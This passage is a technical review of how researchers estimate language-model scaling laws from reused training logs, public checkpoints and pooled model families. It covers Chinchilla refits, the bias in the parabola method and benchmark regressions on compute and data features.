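# Estimating scaling trends from reused and publicly released model checkpoints

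## What a scaling trend is, and why researchers estimate it from existing models

A scaling trend is an estimate of how a measured quantity, such as a language model's prediction error or its score on an exam-style test, changes as the model's size, training data or training computation grows. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to such a trend and then use to predict that quantity for models larger than any in the fit. Developers use these laws to choose a model's size and the amount of text to train it on before paying for training, because they can usually afford to train a very large model only once, as Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues explain in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Most researchers cannot afford to train even smaller models at enough different scales to see a trend, so they estimate it from models that others trained for other purposes.

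### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and their count, N, is the usual measure of a model's size. Text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and D is the number of tokens in training. At each position in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the average, over all positions, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the token that came next, so a lower loss is better. A loss of 2.06 means that the geometric mean of these probabilities is about 13%, an average that very low probabilities pull down sharply. Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly on a fixed test, such as MMLU, a large collection of four-option exam questions.

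Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Outsiders rarely know it exactly and use an approximation from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, the network does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much again. That makes 6N operations per token, and over the whole run

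C ≈ 6ND.

Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) states explicitly that the approximation assumes the model sees its data once; a second pass over the same text uses as much compute as the first. The approximation also leaves out the embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into vectors) and the part of the compute that grows with the length of text the model reads at a time. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 papers on scaling, warn that the formula may fail for models that read 128,000 tokens or more at once. Researchers often have no better option for released models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, searched papers and other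 public information for N and D and computed C from them, but they could not do this for GPT-4 because they lacked the figures.

### Two formulas for loss

The simpler formula relates loss to compute alone. In the notation of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, it is

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α).

L∞ is the loss that would remain however much compute was used. A sets the scale of the loss above L∞, and α sets how fast that loss falls as compute increases. Subtracting L∞ from the loss and plotting the remainder against compute on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with slope −α.

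Kaplan and colleagues fitted a formula with no floor and found an exponent of about 0.05 for the best use of a given compute budget. At that rate, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes roughly a million times the compute. They noted that the curve must flatten before loss reaches zero. Exponents from formulas with and without a floor are not comparable.

The second formula, from Hoffmann and colleagues, separates size from data:

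L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the added loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the added loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these two terms, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The formula is often called "Chinchilla", after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their conclusions.

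Numbers help here. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 245 of the original runs from a published chart, set aside five outliers and refitted the constants: E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43, β = 0.3658. For the model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, the three terms come to 1.817, 0.182 and 0.066, a loss of about 2.06. Doubling the parameters would take off a further 0.039. Doubling the tokens would cost the same compute and take off only 0.015, so at this point size is the tighter constraint. (The example already stretches the formula, since the original runs stopped at around 500 billion tokens.)

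The refit was needed because the constants in the original paper were wrong. The optimiser had stopped too early, and rounding added to the error. The published constants implied that the best use of a compute budget was about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected constants imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla.

Even a careful fit leaves considerable uncertainty. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for constants that fit the data at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When they extrapolated these fits to 300 times the largest run, the estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread arises because the standard procedure stops short of the best fit, but they also show on synthetic data that a wide spread can remain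 when the fit is nearly perfect. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* adds that the three-term formula often fits worse than alternatives and lacks theoretical support. It remains popular because its terms are easy to interpret and researchers can use it to decide how to divide a budget. It is safest to treat the formula as a summary of the range that the runs covered.

### Why accuracy gets an S-shaped curve

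Accuracy cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1, but a straight line drawn against the logarithm of compute will cross both limits if it runs far enough. The usual remedy is to pass the line through the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

accuracy = σ(a + b·log C).

Here a sets the general level and b the steepness. The curve is flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. Multiple-choice tests raise the lower end, because guessing among four options still scores 0.25 on average. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by modeling accuracy as 0.25 + 0.75·σ(x), where x is underlying ability. Equal increases in x then produce unequal gains in accuracy. Moving x from 0 to 1 raises accuracy from 62.5% to about 80%, while moving it from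 3 to 4 raises accuracy from 96.4% to 98.7%.

The flat lower end hides progress in small models. *About Delphi*, the documentation for a set of models from the open research community Marin, reports that benchmark accuracy stays near chance below about 10²¹ operations, while the probabilities the models give to the right answers improve smoothly. A researcher with only accuracy scores for small models would have almost no trend to fit.

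There is some evidence that the S-shape is right. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitted curves to the near-best scores (the 98th percentile) that open models reached at each level of compute on six benchmarks. The S-curve fitted almost as closely as a more flexible rising curve and was slightly better calibrated on later models. Their version lets the top of the S sit below 100%, which makes sense for a benchmark with flawed questions. It is hard to estimate where that top lies if every model in the pool is still on the lower half of the curve.

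### Controlled suites and pooled estimates

In a controlled suite, a team trains all the models for the comparison and varies only the factors under study. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models this way, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. When two runs in such a suite differ in loss, the cause is size, data or chance. A pooled estimate fits one trend to models from several families or training projects. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share an architecture and a training recipe and differ mainly in size or training length. In a pool, the larger of two models may also have better data, a later release date and a different architecture, and the fit alone cannot separate the effects of these differences.

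The difference depends on how the models were trained, not on who analyses them. Pythia is a public suite of models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from along each training run. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits scaling laws to the five smallest sizes and uses them to predict the three largest. Its data are still controlled, even though it reuses existing models.

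Controlled scaling studies are expensive, so most use small models. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) used 255 models, each trained with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations. The 7-billion-parameter model in the worked example took over 800 times as much compute as the largest of them. Of the 51 papers surveyed by Li and colleagues, only 13 trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters. Marin's Delphi suite had a larger budget and used one recipe for runs from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. Its preregistered forecast came within 0.2% of the largest run's final loss, using 300 times less compute than that run.

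Few groups can repeat that exercise, and a single released family is a poor substitute. Ruan and colleagues say an open family usually has three to five sizes. The three-term loss formula has five unknown constants, so three finished models are too few to determine it, and a straight line fitted to three points leaves only one spare point to check the fit. *Sloth* (2024) argues for using public benchmark data, noting that fitting a separate law to each family would require training several sizes of each. Pooling models from many families gives many more points and a much wider range of compute than any one family has. Ruan and colleagues pooled 77 base models (models after pretraining and before any instruction tuning) from 21 families, fewer than four per family on average.

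### Where the reused models come from

Some researchers reuse the intermediate checkpoints and loss logs of finished training runs. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, gathered such records for 485 pretrained models in more than 40 families, covering 1.9 million training steps, and copied some of the losses by hand from figures in papers. One run yields many data points this way, but developers usually lower the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) towards the end of a run, and loss falls as they do. A checkpoint saved at 100 billion tokens of a longer run therefore tends to have a higher loss than a model whose whole schedule was 100 billion tokens long. Hoffmann and colleagues think this partly explains why Kaplan and colleagues had earlier advised growing models faster than their data. Choshen and colleagues still found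 that including intermediate checkpoints made predictions much more accurate. The supply of such records is limited, since only 17 of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed released their scores or checkpoints.

Released families of final models are easier to find. Each family gives one data point per model size, with N and D taken from the developer's documentation where it exists. Researchers can run any test on these models, including tests devised after the models were trained. Most regressions of benchmark scores on compute use these families. Observational scaling laws also use them, but replace compute with scores on standard benchmarks.

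Leaderboards have the most entries but give the least information about each one. The Open LLM Leaderboard, now retired, ran every submitted open model on the same questions in the same order, so its scores are comparable. Zhang and colleagues used thousands of entries from its two versions and ran about 2,400 newer models through the same tests. But many entries are tuned variants of a shared base model, with the same pretraining compute. Ten thousand rows may contain only a few dozen distinct values of C, and differences between rows with the same C come from changes made after pretraining.

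### Predicting and explaining

A trend fitted to models pooled from different developers can predict some scores well and others badly. In an invented example, an older developer has models at 10²² and 10²³ operations that score 40% and 45%. A newer developer with better data has models at 10²³ and 10²⁴ that score 60% and 65%. Each developer gains 5 points for every tenfold increase in compute, but the best straight line through all four models rises by 12.5 points per tenfold increase and passes through 65% at 10²⁴. That is a reasonable guess for the next model that a well-funded newcomer releases at 10²⁴. It is probably too high for the older developer scaling up its existing recipe to 10²⁴, because that developer's own trend predicts 50%.

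The first guess is a prediction about models like those in the pool. The second is about what would happen if this recipe were scaled up, a causal question whose answer depends on the slope within the recipe. Pooled estimates work for the first kind of question and for description, such as how well open models trained with a given amount of compute score today.

When Zhang and colleagues ordered base models by compute, the next larger model scored lower in roughly three cases out of ten, depending on the benchmark. The near-best scores of tuned models rose with compute much more steadily, and a curve fitted to one period's releases predicted the next period's well on four of the six benchmarks. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, newer models scored above the old curve at the same compute. The curve had predicted scores well while the population of models stayed roughly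 the same, but then training recipes changed.

A prediction can also be accurate when some of its constants come from another model family. Choshen and colleagues found that all five constants of the three-term formula often differ sharply between families. They then took the two constants for model size from one earlier study and estimated only the other three for each new family. For OLMo, an open family, this method predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1% from checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. For OPT, Meta's open family, its error in predicting the loss of the 175-billion-parameter model was 15% to 37%, depending on the size of the model it started from. The accurate OLMo prediction therefore does not show that OLMo's loss depends on size as the borrowed constants describe.

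Statistical error bars do not capture all the uncertainty in a trend either. Cai and colleagues say that the families in their statistical model are a working grouping, not a random sample of all possible families, so their uncertainty estimates hold only under the model they fitted. Developers' choices about which models to train and release can also bias the trend. A recipe that nobody in the pool used could do better at the same compute, a limitation that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge for their own curves.

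Answering causal questions requires models that vary within a single training recipe. Researchers can train a new controlled suite or use an existing one. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) provides reference models, trained to a fixed standard at several scales, against which researchers can compare a new dataset or method. Ruan and colleagues built their method to avoid training costs, but they accept that those costs are unavoidable for anyone choosing the settings of a pretraining run.

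## Reusing the loss curves of finished training runs

A developer who trains one recipe at several sizes usually logs the loss many times during each run. Anyone with those logs can fit a scaling law to that model family without training a model. Because the recipe is fixed, the law describes the effect of scaling within that recipe. Such logs are scarce, and papers often leave out how they fitted their curves. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 28 described their fitting method and 19 released analysis code.

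Choshen and colleagues built a collection of 485 models to find out which of these records are worth fitting. They used the collection to estimate more than 1,000 scaling laws, each time holding out the largest models in a family and predicting their loss from the smaller ones.

### The fitting procedure

The collection concentrates on families whose largest member has more than 3 billion parameters, among them GPT-3, Gopher, OPT, BLOOM, OLMo and Pythia. It also holds benchmark scores, but every law in the study predicts loss. The formula is the three-term one from Hoffmann and colleagues, with its coefficients written as powers of e:

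L(N, D) = e^E + e^A/N^α + e^B/D^β.

Powers of e are always positive, so a fit cannot produce a negative floor or a negative penalty for small size. For each family with at least three models, Choshen and colleagues remove every model of the largest size. They then search for the five constants that minimise the sum of squared gaps between the formula and the logged losses of the remaining models. The fitted formula predicts the loss of the largest model, and they score the prediction by its absolute relative error:

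error = |actual loss − predicted loss| / actual loss.

Predicting 2.10 when the actual loss is 2.00 is an error of 5%. Loss fluctuates from one checkpoint to the next, so the error is averaged over all the largest model's checkpoints from 30% of its training tokens onward.

This measure ignores whether a prediction is too high or too low. Choshen and colleagues point out that it can therefore understate how useful a law is. Someone choosing between two recipes needs only the difference in their losses, and that difference can still be accurate if both laws' predictions are too high or both are too low.

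### How small an error can be

Two runs that differ only in their random seed end with different losses. Choshen and colleagues cite reported differences of up to 3.5% and treat about 4% as the smallest error that a scaling law can usually achieve. They also looked at published comparisons of training recipes and found no widely adopted change with a reported effect below 4%. Doubling the training tokens of a 400-million-parameter model lowered its loss by roughly 4%, removing duplicate text from Pythia's training data lowered it by about 5%, and training on a different kind of text changed it by about 10%. From such figures they conclude that a scaling law with an error of up to 20% can still separate many choices. That seems generous, since 20% is larger than any of these three effects.

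Expressing errors as percentages of total loss also makes them look smaller than they are. In the earlier example of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, the loss was about 2.06, and 4% of that is 0.08. Only about 0.25 of the loss lies above the floor E, so an error of 0.08 is about a third of the loss that further scaling could remove, and twice the gain from doubling the parameters.

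To test the formula, Choshen and colleagues compared it with a baseline that uses no scaling law and assumes the target model will be no better than the best model in the fit. The baseline's error averaged 18% across families and was almost never below 5%. It is a weak baseline because it assumes that scaling up gains nothing, but it gives a reference point for the percentages below.

### Checkpoints from the middle of a run

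Loss falls as the learning rate drops late in a run, and a mid-run checkpoint comes before most of that drop. Under cosine decay, a common schedule, the learning rate follows half a cosine wave from its peak down to nearly zero at the planned end of training. At 100 billion tokens into a 300-billion-token run, the learning rate is still 75% of its peak. If a fit mixes such checkpoints with finished models, some of the improvement caused by the falling learning rate looks like a benefit of extra data.

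For this reason, most scaling studies train a separate model for each amount of data. Choshen and colleagues tested whether this is necessary by fitting scaling laws to all the checkpoints of each run, then to smaller and smaller portions from the end of training. Using only the end gave clearly worse predictions across the model families they examined. A single run's loss curve constrains the data term at many values of D, and this seems to outweigh the distortion from the schedule.

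Their test favors mid-run checkpoints, however, because the target includes the largest model's losses from 30% of its training onward, and most of those also come from the middle of a schedule. The result is good evidence that logs from small runs predict a larger run's loss curve, but weaker evidence about a model trained on a shorter schedule.

Including the very beginning of training makes the fit worse, because loss often spikes or rises there and the three-term formula cannot represent that. For some model families, such as OPT and Pythia, the error exceeded 15% when the fit used every checkpoint and fell to between 4% and 10% when Choshen and colleagues excluded the first 10 billion tokens. Excluding fewer tokens gave noisier results, and excluding more made almost no difference.

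Logs from the target model itself can also be used. Because its size is fixed, the size term is constant and the fit only has to extrapolate over tokens. Choshen and colleagues found that a reliable estimate can take up to 30% of the full run. By comparison, training a model a tenth of the size on all the same tokens takes about a tenth of the full run's compute.

### Which models to include

Choshen and colleagues found that models closer in size to the target generally predict its loss better, but the effect is weak and uneven. In the GPT-3, Gopher and OPT families, the four smallest models were enough to bring the error below 10%. In Pythia, the smallest models predicted poorly, while the rest predicted about equally well, even for a model 34 times larger.

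A single odd run can make a prediction worse than a long extrapolation does. Adding Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model to the fit made some predictions worse, although it is larger and closer to the target than the models already in the fit. Choshen and colleagues tried to detect such models in advance by leaving out each size in turn and predicting it from the others. This failed, because in 58% of cases, removing the model that was hardest to predict hurt the prediction of the actual target more than removing any other model would have. They recommend using at least five models of different sizes, which may be small. Using several sizes averages out the variation between seeds, as repeating one size with new seeds would, and also shows how loss changes with size.

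This advice is hard to follow for anyone who relies on released models, because they can't train a fifth size as a team planning its own experiment could. If a model family has only three sizes, they can only look for another family.

### Borrowing constants from another family

That second family can supply the size term. Choshen and colleagues took that term's parameters, A and α, from an earlier study of training with limited data, then estimated E, B and β from the checkpoints of a single model. This worked for most of the families they tried, including OLMo, where the error was under 1%. The exception was T5-Pile, an encoder-decoder model.

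The predictions became less accurate the further they extrapolated in model size. For OPT-175B, the error was 37% when extrapolating from the 8.7-billion-parameter model (about 20 times smaller), 25% from the 13-billion one (13 times) and 15% from the 30-billion one (6 times). The first two errors exceed the 18% average error of the guess that uses no scaling law, so the borrowed constants may be no use for extrapolating that far.

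Borrowed constants can work even though the fitted constants differ sharply between families, perhaps because the constants tend to vary together. Choshen and colleagues suggest that the formula may have fewer independent constants than it appears to. When they compared the five constants across families, three combinations accounted for 99.49% of the variation, and A rose almost linearly with α, as B did with β.

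Part of this pattern could come from the fitting itself. Suppose the data in a family fix the size term at some typical size N₀, so that e^A/N₀^α equals a known value t. Then A = ln t + α·ln N₀, a straight line in α. All pairs on that line give about the same loss near N₀, and their predictions diverge only far from it. A pair borrowed from the line would predict loss well for models close to N₀ in size and badly for models far from it, as roughly happened with OLMo and OPT. Four families did not follow the pattern for B and β, and all four were trained on the same text more than once.

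### Refitting the same runs under different choices

Li and colleagues studied how much a scaling law depends on the choices made in fitting it. They used three sets of training runs: the 245 Chinchilla runs recovered from a published chart, runs by Porian and colleagues with models of up to 901 million parameters, and their own runs with models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. They refitted the laws, changing one decision at a time, and compared the optimal model size and amount of data under each law for a given compute budget.

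Some decisions hardly mattered. The approximation C = 6ND gave the same result as a more careful count of operations. Others changed the answer a great deal:

- The range of the data steered the recommendation. When the fit included only models with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the law recommended fewer than 18 beyond 10²² operations. When it included only models with at least 22, the law recommended more than 22.
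- Laws fitted to models that all used one learning rate differed dramatically from one another, depending on the rate. Someone who reuses finished runs cannot go back and tune it.
- When the search for constants started from the values that Hoffmann and colleagues had published, it ended almost exactly there on the Chinchilla runs. A search from 4,500 other starting points found a closer fit elsewhere. A refit can therefore appear to confirm an earlier law simply because the search began at that law.

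Li and colleagues also tried the formula from Kaplan and colleagues, and it consistently implied that the best amount of training data was a single data point. They attribute this at least partly to details missing from the original paper. Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning*, likewise observe that the law depends on the range of model sizes, since a set of very large models yields a different law from a set of small ones.

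In these refits, mid-run checkpoints sometimes made the fits more stable and closer to the law of Hoffmann and colleagues, but the effect depended on the other decisions. Choshen and colleagues judged such checkpoints more favorably, most likely because they scored a law by the loss it predicted, while Li and colleagues looked at the division of a compute budget it implied. The best division is much harder to estimate because loss changes very little near it.

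With the corrected Chinchilla constants, predicted loss changes little when the same compute is split differently between parameters and tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens has a predicted loss of 2.065, compared with 2.039 for one with 28 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. The number of tokens per parameter drops from about 286 to 18, but the loss changes by only 1.3%, well within the variation between seeds. A scaling law can therefore predict loss to within a few percent and still lead to a poor choice of model size.

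### Refits of Pythia and Chinchilla runs

*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* distinguishes these two kinds of success by refitting public data. For Pythia, it fits the five model sizes from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, then predicts the loss of the models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. Loss was measured on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, so the errors are not strictly comparable with those for loss on general text.

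A power law without a floor missed the held-out losses by 22% on average. It kept falling where the real curve had begun to flatten, and at 12 billion parameters it predicted a loss that was 0.50 too low. Adding a floor as a third constant cut the average error to 5.9%. With the floor, the error was 10.2% for the second set of Pythia models, which the developers trained on the same text with duplicates removed. Choshen and colleagues report similar errors, of 4% to 10%, after dropping early checkpoints.

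More flexible formulas extrapolated worse. A five-term version fit the small models better than the three-term one, with an average error of 2.1% against 2.7%, but its error on the large models rose to 33%. Over only a 20-fold range of model sizes, the extra terms have nearly the same shape. Changes in one term can therefore offset changes in another with almost no effect on the fit to the small models, and noise in those models then determines the prediction at 12 billion parameters. A close fit to the available sizes is therefore no evidence that a formula will extrapolate.

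For Chinchilla, the fit used the 221 digitised runs with up to 4 billion parameters and held out the 24 larger ones. The exponent in the table measures how fast the best model size grows with compute. If it is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in compute makes the best model size ten times larger.

| Fit | Runs in the fit | Exponent for best model size | Average error on 23 held-out runs | Average error on all 24 |
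|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 221 | 0.67 | 1.92% | 1.96% |
| Power law, high-loss runs removed | 205 | 0.56 | 1.34% | 2.34% |
| Quadratic surface, high-loss runs removed | 205 | 0.53 | 0.79% | 1.86% |
| Reference fit including the large models | 228 | 0.48 | not applicable | not applicable |

All three laws fitted to small models predict the large ones to within about 2%, but they imply very different model sizes. If compute increases a thousandfold, an exponent of 0.67 implies a model about 100 times larger, while the reference exponent of 0.48 implies one 28 times larger.

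Removing high-loss runs from the fit improved predictions for the remaining kind of run but made them much worse for high-loss runs. The digitised records do not include each run's learning-rate schedule, so the refit excluded runs with a loss above 3.15 as a proxy for short or badly tuned runs. One of the 24 held-out runs lies above that cutoff. Judging from the two averages for each law, the power law fitted to all the data missed this run by about 3%, while the two laws fitted to trimmed data missed it by roughly 25%.

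### Bias in Chinchilla's parabola method

Hoffmann and colleagues also used a simpler method to find the best model size, which Meta, DeepSeek and many others have since adopted. Researchers train models of different sizes at each of several compute budgets, using fewer tokens for larger models so that 6ND stays constant. For each budget, they fit a parabola to the losses against the logarithm of model size and take its lowest point as the best size. They then draw a line through these points to extrapolate to larger budgets.

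*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu et al., 2026) shows that this method gives wrong answers even on data without noise. Loss rises on one side of the minimum because the model has too few parameters, at a rate set by α, and on the other because it has seen too few tokens, at a rate set by β. If α and β differ, the curve is steeper on one side. A parabola is symmetrical, so its lowest point lands slightly away from the true minimum.

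With Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants, extrapolating to 10²⁴ operations underestimated the best number of tokens by 0.3% when the sampled sizes were within a factor of 2 of the optimum, and by 5.1% when they were within a factor of 16. With one exponent three times the other, the errors were 1.7% and 23%. The percentage error is the same at every budget, so the line has the right slope but is too low.

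Real experiments have a second problem, because nobody knows the best size before running them. If the sampled sizes are centred away from the best size by the same factor at every budget, again only the height of the line is wrong. If that factor grows with the budget, the slope is wrong too, and the error increases the further the line is extrapolated.

Czech and colleagues digitised the runs behind Meta's Llama 3 and reproduced the published exponent with the parabola method. At the compute budget of the largest Llama 3 model, 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, this method gave an optimal token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the three-term formula did. They estimate that the better split between parameters and tokens could have reached the same loss with 6.5% less compute, a saving of about $1.4 million (90% interval $412,000 to $2.9 million). Asymmetry in the loss curves explains little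 of this gap, since α and β are nearly equal for Llama 3. Most of the gap disappeared when they filtered out budgets with off-centre samples or with curves too flat to locate a minimum. For the Chinchilla runs, similar filters cut the estimated waste of compute from 37.9% to 12.5%.

These costs come from comparing two fitted curves. No one trained a second model of that size with the other division of compute, so the dollar figure depends on the direct fit being right. The evidence against the parabola is stronger on noise-free data, where the true answer is known.

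Czech and colleagues recommend a way of fitting the full formula that avoids much of the trouble with starting points. For any fixed α and β, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares gives their best values exactly, and the computer has to search over only two numbers instead of five. On simulated data without noise, this method recovered all five constants almost perfectly. However, a wide range of other fits can match the same runs nearly as well, as Mlodozeniec and Frei found, and the method cannot narrow that range. Anyone who reuses published runs is also limited to the sizes and budgets that the original team chose.

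## Regressing benchmark scores on size, compute and training choices across families

Researchers who want more model sizes than one family offers can pool finished models from many families. In the simplest version, each model is one data point with a benchmark score, a parameter count N, a number of training tokens D and compute C = 6ND. Regressing the scores on log C, or on log N and log D separately, estimates how much the score rises across the pool for each tenfold increase in C, N or D.

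*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) is a small example of this design. It covers 41 open models and a task that requires tracking what a character wrongly believes. In a regression, log parameters, log tokens and whether the model had instruction tuning together explained 44% of the variation in accuracy. Only size had a statistically significant coefficient, of about 8 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters. The best model, OLMo 2 13B, was less than half the size of OLMo 2 32B, which was also in the pool.

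### Owen's study for Epoch AI

David Owen applied the design on a larger scale in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The paper covers 11 model architectures at 36 sizes, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute, and uses scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks.

Two models can use the same compute but divide it differently between parameters and tokens, so Owen converted each model's N and D into a single number, which Epoch AI calls scaled compute. He used a scaling law to predict the model's loss, then calculated how much compute would reach that loss with the best possible division. The earlier example model, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, took 8.4 × 10²² operations to train. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, a model with about 20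 billion parameters and 380 billion tokens would reach the same loss using 4.5 × 10²² operations. That is the example model's scaled compute, little more than half of what its training used.

Owen then fitted an S-curve to benchmark scores against scaled compute. He kept the curves simple because he had only tens of data points per task. The loss in this method comes from a formula, so two models with the same N and D get the same scaled compute even if one had much better training text. Any benefit from the better text shows up as scatter around the curve.

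To test the curves, Owen hid the models with the most scaled compute, fitted the curve to the rest and compared its predictions with the hidden scores. The average error was 6 percentage points when he predicted one order of magnitude ahead, and it grew when he predicted further ahead. Predictions were poor when all the models in the fit had low scores, on the flat lower end of the curve.

The same method gave a forecast that, if the trends held, BIG-Bench scores could pass 80%, which Epoch AI took as human level, at around 6 × 10²⁵ operations of scaled compute. The forecast put the chance of passing 80% by 5 × 10²⁶ operations at about 90%.

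Individual tasks were harder to predict than the averages. Owen could predict over half of them with an error below 10%, but a few had much larger errors, especially tasks scored by multiple choice. Averaging explains some of this difference. If 20 tasks each jump from 0% to 100% at a different level of compute, each jump is hard to foresee, but the average rises in steps of only 5 points. Averaging also reduces noise. A score on 100 questions has a standard error of up to 5 points, while the average over 20 such tasks has a standard error of about 1 point. A good forecast of the average is therefore little help in predicting when a particular ability will appear.

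The study was part of a dispute at the time over whether new abilities appear unpredictably as models grow. Epoch AI argued that earlier work had found scores unpredictable partly because it covered few models. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) examined the same claim on BIG-Bench, mostly using general machine-learning methods instead of a fixed curve, and included details of the test setup as inputs alongside model scale.

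### Later regressions on compute

Ruan and colleagues later replaced compute with benchmark-derived scores because they thought families differ too much in how efficiently they turn compute into ability for a direct pooled law. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) applied a back-test like Owen's within Pythia alone, predicting the 12-billion-parameter model from checkpoints trained with less compute. Predictions became reliable once the compute of the largest checkpoint in the fit was within about 2 to 2.5 orders of magnitude of the target's. Using N and D as separate inputs fitted the known checkpoints more closely but did not predict the target significantly better. These results come from a single recipe, so they are not evidence for or against pooling across families.

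Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) ran the largest recent regression of this kind in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. The outcome was the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(y/(1 − y)), after a correction for guessing. The inputs were log compute and terms for release period and developer. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, which would raise a score of 20% to about 36%, or 50% to about 69%.

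Compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores, and all the inputs together left 47% unexplained. When Mertens and colleagues split the models of the ten main developers at the median compute, the slope was 1.10 in the lower half and 0.47 in the upper half, a difference that a single slope hides. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, since 770 of the leaderboard models derive from only 211 base models.

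### Adding architecture and training data

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, asked how much better a regression predicts scores if it also includes developers' other choices. They collected 92 open base models from 2019 to 2024, ranging from about 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They included only dense transformers, in which every token uses all the parameters, and only those with public parameter and token counts. Seventeen of the 92 are Pythia models.

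For each model they recorded three kinds of feature:

- Architecture, including the number of attention heads, the type of layer normalisation (a step that rescales values inside the network), the method of encoding word positions and the maximum text length.
- Pretraining data, including total tokens and the shares of web text, code, books, reference works, academic text and English.
- Properties of text that the model wrote with no prompt. They sampled 5,000 to 10,000 passages from each model and used another language model to sort them by type.

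The generated samples substituted for training data that many developers do not publish. For models with public training data, the share of web text in the samples tracked the real share closely (a correlation of 0.92). The correlation was lower for code (0.68) and weak for books (0.37).

Liu and colleagues predicted scores on 12 benchmarks with XGBoost, which adds together the predictions of many small decision trees. A decision tree splits the models into groups by yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model has more than 3 billion parameters, and predicts the typical score in each group. Trees can represent complicated combinations of features but cannot extrapolate, because every model larger than the largest in the training set falls into the same group. XGBoost therefore cannot replace Owen's curves for forecasting.

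They fitted the trees on two-thirds of the models and tested them on the remaining third, rotating which third was held out. Starting from size and tokens, they kept adding whichever feature reduced the test error most until no feature helped. The table gives average errors in percentage points on five of the benchmarks. The straight line and the first set of trees both use only size and tokens.

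| Benchmark | Guessing the median score | Straight line in log size and log tokens | Trees with size and tokens | Trees with added features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 15.65 | 11.03 | 6.04 | 5.10 |
| MMLU, with five worked examples | 12.25 | 8.39 | 3.97 | 3.54 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 16.89 | 9.60 | 9.51 | 6.85 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 11.79 | 8.61 | 8.08 | 6.93 |
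| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 3.72 | 3.40 | 2.75 | 2.29 |

Adding the extra features reduced the error by 3% to 28% compared with using size and tokens alone, depending on the benchmark. On GSM8K and MMLU, changing the shape of the fitted curve helped far more than adding features did. Scale was the main predictor on most benchmarks, but a straight line fit its relationship to scores poorly.

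The improvement from extra features is probably somewhat overstated, because Liu and colleagues added a feature only if it lowered test error on the same 92 models they used to report the results. Their significance tests repeated the procedure with 50 random seeds, which shows that the improvement is stable for these models but not that it would hold for new ones. They also don't describe keeping families together when splitting the data. If the splits were random, a Pythia model could be in the test set while its counterpart, trained on the same text with duplicates removed, was in the training set.

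### Which features mattered, and why they need not be causes

The share of code in the pretraining data was the most informative feature apart from scale. Models with more than about 20–25% code were predicted to do better on HumanEval and worse on LAMBADA and other language tests. A share of 15–25% code seemed a reasonable compromise. Models whose unprompted text contained many question words did better on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, and models that wrote more web-like text did worse on TruthfulQA. Architectural choices unrelated to scale mattered little, although the type of layer normalisation and positional encoding helped in some cases.

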